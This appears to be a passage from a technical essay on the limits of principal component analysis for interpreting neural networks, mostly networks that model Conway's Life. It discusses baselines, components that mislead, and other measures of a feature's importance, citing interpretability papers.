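
Ferry and colleagues then ran PCA on visible object tokens alone, which removed both of those distinctions. In the resulting plots, tokens were grouped by the object they belonged to after the last attention step, and by token identity at the end of the network. Larger differences had obscured these patterns in the first analysis.

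Colouring a plot by one feature can mislead when the component mixes several. In the example with variances of 1.0 and 0.9, the first feature alone explains 77 percent of the variance in the PC1 scores, so a plot coloured by it would show a convincing gradient. The second feature alone explains 33 percent, and the two together explain all the variance. The researcher should regress each component's scores on all the candidate features at once, then see how far R² falls when each one is left out. The regression should include counts both as a number and as nine separate labels, in case they lie on a curve.

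Candidate explanations for a component should include dull ones, such as position, token type, local density and the length of the activation vector. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan compared PC1 with five quantities, including the token's frequency and its position. None of the five had an R² above 0.21, but the correlation between PC1 and vector length was above 0.999.

The name must also hold on boards not used in the PCA. To test this, the researcher keeps μ and the components fixed, projects activations from the new boards, and applies the original regression to the new scores. Boards with a different density are especially useful, because a component that mixes state and count may have been given its name because the two were correlated on the original boards.

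A component's name should hold for networks trained from other random seeds. To check this, the researcher can run the same boards through each network and compare which features explain the component scores. Comparing the component vectors directly is pointless because each network may use a differently rotated activation space. When two eigenvalues are close, comparing the plane spanned by both components is better, because the plane can stay the same while the components rotate within it.

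### Baselines

Token embeddings provide the simplest baseline. A Life network has two cell tokens, so their embeddings differ along one direction. If PC1 at layer 3 has a cosine similarity near 1 or −1 with that direction, it may be only the input, carried forward by the residual stream. With a larger vocabulary, the embeddings can contain learned structure. Shai and colleagues found that, after training, their 433 token embeddings varied along only about 12 directions, and successive components sorted the tokens by the output of each hidden process. Neither pattern was present before training.

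An untrained network shows what the architecture and the data produce without training. Suppose the network adds cell and position embeddings that start as random vectors with entries of equal variance. On 8×8 boards with density 0.3, PC1 then separates live from dead cells and explains about 30 percent of the variance, while the next component explains only about 2 percent. A top component like the one plugyawn found in Interfere's early layers could therefore appear before any training.

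In other cases the baseline shows that training made the difference. Delisle and Tan ran the same text through Pythia-160M and three randomly initialised copies. PC1's share of the variance stayed between 3.7 and 5.0 percent at every layer of the untrained copies, but reached 93 percent in the trained model. In Shai and colleagues' network of width 120, capturing 95 percent of the variance took about 100 components before training and 11 afterwards. Tracking the five processes separately should take 10, and tracking every combination of their states would take 135. A network of width 120 can't have 135 components, so the similar results from networks of width 480 are more convincing evidence.

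Shuffled data help to judge how many components exceed noise. The researcher shuffles each of the 512 columns independently, which preserves each column's variance but destroys the correlations between columns, and runs PCA again. After many repetitions, a component counts as more than noise if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95 percent of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank.

Some such threshold is necessary because even pure noise has a largest component. For N independent vectors of width d whose entries all have variance σ², the largest eigenvalue is about

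σ²(1 + √(d/N))²

For pure noise with 512 entries per vector, the largest eigenvalue expected from 1,000 vectors is 2.9 times the average. With 320,000 vectors, it is only 8 percent above the average. But the 64 cells of a board share much of their information, so 320,000 vectors from 5,000 boards carry less information than 320,000 independent ones, and shuffling cell by cell sets the noise threshold too low. A simple check is to compute the components on half the boards and measure the variance along them on the other half.

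Shuffling can also reject a real component. If "alive" lay along a single coordinate, permuting that column would leave its variance intact, and the shuffled data would have an equally large eigenvalue. Applying the same random rotation to all the activation vectors before shuffling avoids this, because it spreads the feature over many coordinates without changing the original eigenvalues. Components that pass may still be uninteresting, since the position embeddings of an 8×8 board alone can produce up to 63 of them.

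## Why the top components are a poor guide to importance

A researcher who concludes that a network prioritises whatever the first principal component (PC1) tracks is assuming that the directions along which activations vary most also matter most to the output. plugyawn reasoned roughly this way about the Interfere network, where PC1 separated live cells from dead ones.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives conditions under which principal components would be the best directions for explaining a network's predictions. One condition is that the later layers preserve distances, so that a large difference between two activation vectors always produces a large difference in the output. The paper calls its assumptions extremely stringent, and a network that predicts the next state in Life can't meet this one. For example, if the neighbour count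 is represented linearly, going from five live neighbours to eight moves the activation vector three times as far as going from two to three. But only the change from two to three affects the next state, by bringing a dead cell to life.

### Two features that matter equally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the premise on networks that had to compute two equally important features. A multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers received a list of random bits and gave two yes-or-no answers. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The features were independent, each determined one output, and the trained network got both right on all the test data.

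Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. Anyone who looked only at that plot would wrongly conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

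When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the easy output stayed perfect, but the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead damaged the easy output first. They also plotted networks that learned between one and four easy features alongside the hard one. The hard feature appeared on the third component when there was one easy feature, and one component later for each easy feature added. A network that models a whole board has dozens of cells to track, which could push a harder feature well beyond the components people usually plot.

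The network did use both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average effects of a feature's two values and added multiples of it to the activations. This could flip either feature's output on every test input. The other output stayed the same unless they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction.

The hard output also flipped after a smaller push, as the variances predict. If a yes-or-no feature is true half the time and moves the activation vector by a distance d, its variance is d²/4, so a feature with a tenth of the variance moves the vector √10, or about 3.2, times less far. The output layer can make up for the shorter distance with larger weights, so the network can store the hard feature with low variance without losing accuracy.

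### Why the easy feature takes up more room

Even before training, a linear probe could read the easy feature from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98 percent accuracy, and training raised this to 100 percent almost immediately. But the feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature.

Learning order explains some of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

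The other main cause is that a non-linear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute the XOR of two bits as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations, and a regression on the final answer misses them. To include them, Lampinen and colleagues regressed the activations on one label for each possible pattern of the hard feature's input bits, which lets a linear regression capture any function of those bits. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

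A feature's variance share also depends on how common the feature is. Lampinen and colleagues compared features true for 50 percent of inputs with features true for 10 percent, and the rarer ones had smaller variance shares. They point out that common features get more training updates. But part of the effect is arithmetic. The variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 10 percent, so the rarer feature would have 36 percent as much variance even if both moved the activations equally far.

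In transformers that output eight features one after another, earlier features explained more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues randomised the order across 128 datasets, so this isn't due to the features' content. The ranking can also change within one network. In transformers trained on bracket strings, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, which reads the input, while the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output.

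Networks don't always favour the easiest feature. Convolutional networks trained to classify an object's colour, texture and shape favoured colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, which have residual connections, favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. They switched to colour and texture when the images also contained two irrelevant objects and the labels were binary. Multilayer perceptrons trained with Adam, a common optimisation method, and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature, but only once training had fully converged. Because of these exceptions, a researcher can't simply discount easy features by a standard factor.

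### What a network loses with its lower components

A missing feature is easy to overlook if the test data rarely require it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers of width 32 on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The second attention layer does this by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier ones.

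Friedman and colleagues projected these queries and keys onto their top singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training strings. Singular vectors are like principal components, but they are computed without subtracting the mean first. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified network needed only four dimensions to reproduce nearly 100 percent of the original network's predictions. On strings with new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

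When the simplified attention was wrong on the shorter strings with new patterns, it usually landed too early, by an even number of positions. Matching brackets are always separated by an even number of positions, so the top dimensions had preserved whether the depth was odd or even but lost precision about the depth itself. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original model predicted about 75 percent of closing brackets correctly. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

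Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java code. They reduced one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16 and checked whether the network still predicted the characters it had originally predicted correctly. For words that had already appeared in the same function, reducing the most sensitive head lowered agreement with the original network to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because code offers other clues to the right bracket.

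Some of the loss may come from the choice of data. A direction that the network needs only for deep nesting varies little on shallow strings, so the top components computed from those strings leave it out. But simplification doesn't always reduce performance. When Friedman and colleagues gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data, the simplified network did slightly better on deep nesting than the original.

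An omission could go unnoticed in the same way in HighLife, the variant of Life in which a dead cell also comes alive with six live neighbours. Suppose a simplified network treats six neighbours as five. It will get only 0.7 percent of cells wrong on random boards with density 0.3, but 8.9 percent at density 0.7. A simplification that looks harmless on ordinary boards should therefore also be tested on boards that use the rarer parts of the rule.

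### Components that don't describe the board

A top component may not track any fact about the modelled world. Friedman and colleagues found that, in the bracket networks, the first components of the vectors that the first attention layer gathers encoded token position. A known hand-written algorithm for the same task needs only information about whether each bracket opens or closes.

Smooth position vectors can also fill the top components with waves. Dyer and Kording warn about this, citing a 2023 study by Shinn. For example, suppose a board wraps around and its eight columns have position vectors whose dot product is 1 for a column with itself, 0.6 for adjacent columns, 0.2 for columns two apart and 0 for all others. Because the dot product depends only on the distance between columns, the component scores are exact sine and cosine waves across the board. The first two components account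 for 68 percent of the variance, and plotting one against the other arranges the columns in a circle. The circle would appear under any rule, so it isn't evidence of how the network computes the next state.

Dyer and Kording also show that a single bell-shaped cloud of points, a set of separate clusters and a drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

The unusually long activation vectors that can dominate PCA come from massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as a few coordinates that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. They still add variance when PCA pools positions, because that token differs so much from the others. Suppose ordinary activation vectors lie at a typical distance of 1 from their average, and one token in 64 always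 has the same vector, 30 units from that average. That token accounts for about 93 percent of the variance. Removing massive activations can make a model worse, because they influence where attention goes. A component can therefore be important to a network without containing any information about the input.

How often this happens depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held only about 9 percent of the variance on average in the models it examined. Small board-game networks may not have massive activations.

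### Evidence in favour of top components

High-variance components often matter. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They removed components or neurons in order of the variance each explained and measured the effect on classification accuracy. Removing the top components strongly affected the network's function, and participants in a user study found these components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

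This is a good reason to look at components before neurons. It also fits the experiments on easy and hard features, where dropping the top components ruined the easy output. But the remaining components may still matter, because average accuracy over many kinds of images changes little when the model loses a feature that only a few images require.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues found that PCA can miss features that independent component analysis recovers. They built a bank of 28 edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, even with six components. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require its directions to be perpendicular, recovered all three. In the first layer of the image network InceptionV1, PCA missed two of the seven features they expected,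 while independent component analysis missed none. They identified the features by looking at generated images, which they acknowledge is subjective.

### Three measures of importance

The loss after removing a feature, the change in output per unit of movement, and the variance share considered alongside the probe's accuracy are all better guides to importance than a component's rank. The earlier averaging example shows how far the first two measures can differ from variance. In that example, a cell's state s had eight times the variance of its neighbour count n. Suppose the later layers read both exactly and apply the rules of Life without error, on boards with density 0.3.

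To remove a feature, we can replace its component with the one from a random cell on another board. If we swap s, the prediction is wrong when n = 2 and the two states differ, which happens 12.5 percent of the time (0.296 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If we swap n, 41.4 percent of predictions are wrong. By this measure the count matters 3.3 times as much as the state, even though it has an eighth of the variance.

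With the distance between the two states set to 1, changing s moves the activation vector by 1 and changes the next state of 29.6 percent of cells. Adding one live neighbour moves the vector by only 1/8 but changes the next state of 52 percent, so the count has about 14 times the effect per unit of distance. The table gives the count's value divided by the state's, with and without a gain of 3 on the count.

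| Measure | No gain | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Errors after a swap | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Output changes per unit of movement | 14 | 4.7 |

The gain makes no difference to what the network computes, but only the swap gives the same answer in both columns.

Removal is the most direct of these measures, but it takes the most compute because every feature and layer needs its own runs. It also requires a good direction, and it can underestimate a feature's importance if the network has a second copy of it. Setting the component to its average is simpler than swapping it, but here it would give every cell a state of 0.3, which no real cell has.

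Removing a feature can also exaggerate its importance. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of sparse autoencoders by how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations. Several features jointly reconstructed PC1 while their other parts cancelled out, so removing one feature left those other parts uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of each feature outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 percent of the rise in loss. Much of the features' apparent importance therefore came from how the autoencoder divided up the activations.

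The output change per unit of movement takes less computation to measure, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient, the slope of the output along every direction at once. However, the slope applies only to small changes. At five live neighbours it may be zero, although a larger change in the count would alter the prediction. The slope also gives higher scores to features that move the activations only slightly. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, it would score the hard one about three times higher, while PCA ranks the easy one higher. Multiplying the slope by the distance that the feature typically moves the activations corrects for both the slope's bias towards the hard feature and PCA's bias towards the easy one, and the two features come out about equal, as they should.

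Researchers can report a feature's variance share beside the probe's accuracy with almost no extra work, because they already have the activations. The share helps identify features that are easy to miss in a plot. For example, a hard feature with perfect probe accuracy and 5 percent of the variance is an obvious candidate for an intervention. The share doesn't measure importance, though, and training choices such as weight decay can change it. If one component accounts for most of the variance, researchers should also calculate the share without it. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

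A probe's ranking cannot replace any of these. *Much Easier Said Than Done* studied four image networks and found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes picked out and the units whose removal hurt performance. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity better predicted how much removing it hurt performance.

Even with better measures of importance, researchers still have to choose which features to measure. In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that people usually choose targets for interventions with PCA, regression or clustering, so features that those methods miss never get tested. They call this a "streetlight effect". A strong edit to one feature can also mask the contribution of another, which makes the first look like the whole mechanism. Researchers can't solve this by ignoring variance, because most directions are irrelevant. In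 the paper's two-output network, for example, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer could affect the answers.

They recommend starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour. This is feasible for Life. A researcher can preserve a cell's components for s and n, replace the rest of its activation vector with values from another board, and check the predictions for all 18 combinations of s and n. If any predictions change, the list of features is incomplete or the directions are wrong.

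### Structure in the activations and in the computation

There is a more general argument against using PCA or any other method to choose features from a single layer's activations. The activations contain patterns that come from the data, such as the clustering of live cells on evolved Life boards, and the network may never use these patterns. The network may also rely on a direction that hardly stands out in the activations.

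The detector for "exactly three live neighbours" from earlier illustrates the second problem. It has three hidden units, a = max(n − 2, 0), b = max(n − 3, 0) and c = max(n − 4, 0), and its output is a − 2b + c. The output therefore depends only on the direction (1, −2, 1)/√6. On boards with density 0.3, this direction accounts for 2.3 percent of the variance in the three units. PC1 accounts for 93 percent but is almost exactly orthogonal to this direction. It mostly tracks how far the count exceeds two, which the network uses only as an intermediate step. The component closest to the output's direction is the last one, with 1.4 percent of the variance.

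Activations also don't show how the network divides up the information in them. If a layer contains both s and n, later layers might read the two separately or respond to each of the 18 combinations as a unit, and the activations could be identical in both cases. Lampinen and colleagues mention an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate values contain everything the calculation needs, but in a form designed to be unreadable. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler codes.

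One reply to the argument is that interventions can distinguish the features a network uses from those it represents but does not use. This works for features already under consideration, although a direction that only overlaps with the right one may also pass the test. Another reply is that a description in human terms is valuable even if the network divides the information differently. For example, knowing that a layer contains the neighbour count is useful even before we know how the next layer uses it. But the 512 raw coordinates also describe the activations completely, and nobody would accept them as an explanation.

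Studying the weights alone wouldn't be enough either, because the same weights could process any data with the same number of symbols. The researcher also needs the inputs to tell that a direction stands for live neighbours. Combining activations with information from later layers is more promising. In the three-unit detector, the gradient of the output is (1, −2, 1) on every board, so computing it once gives the right direction. In a deeper network, the gradient varies between boards and can vanish where a small change doesn't affect the prediction, so the researcher needs boards on which the feature is close to changing the outcome.
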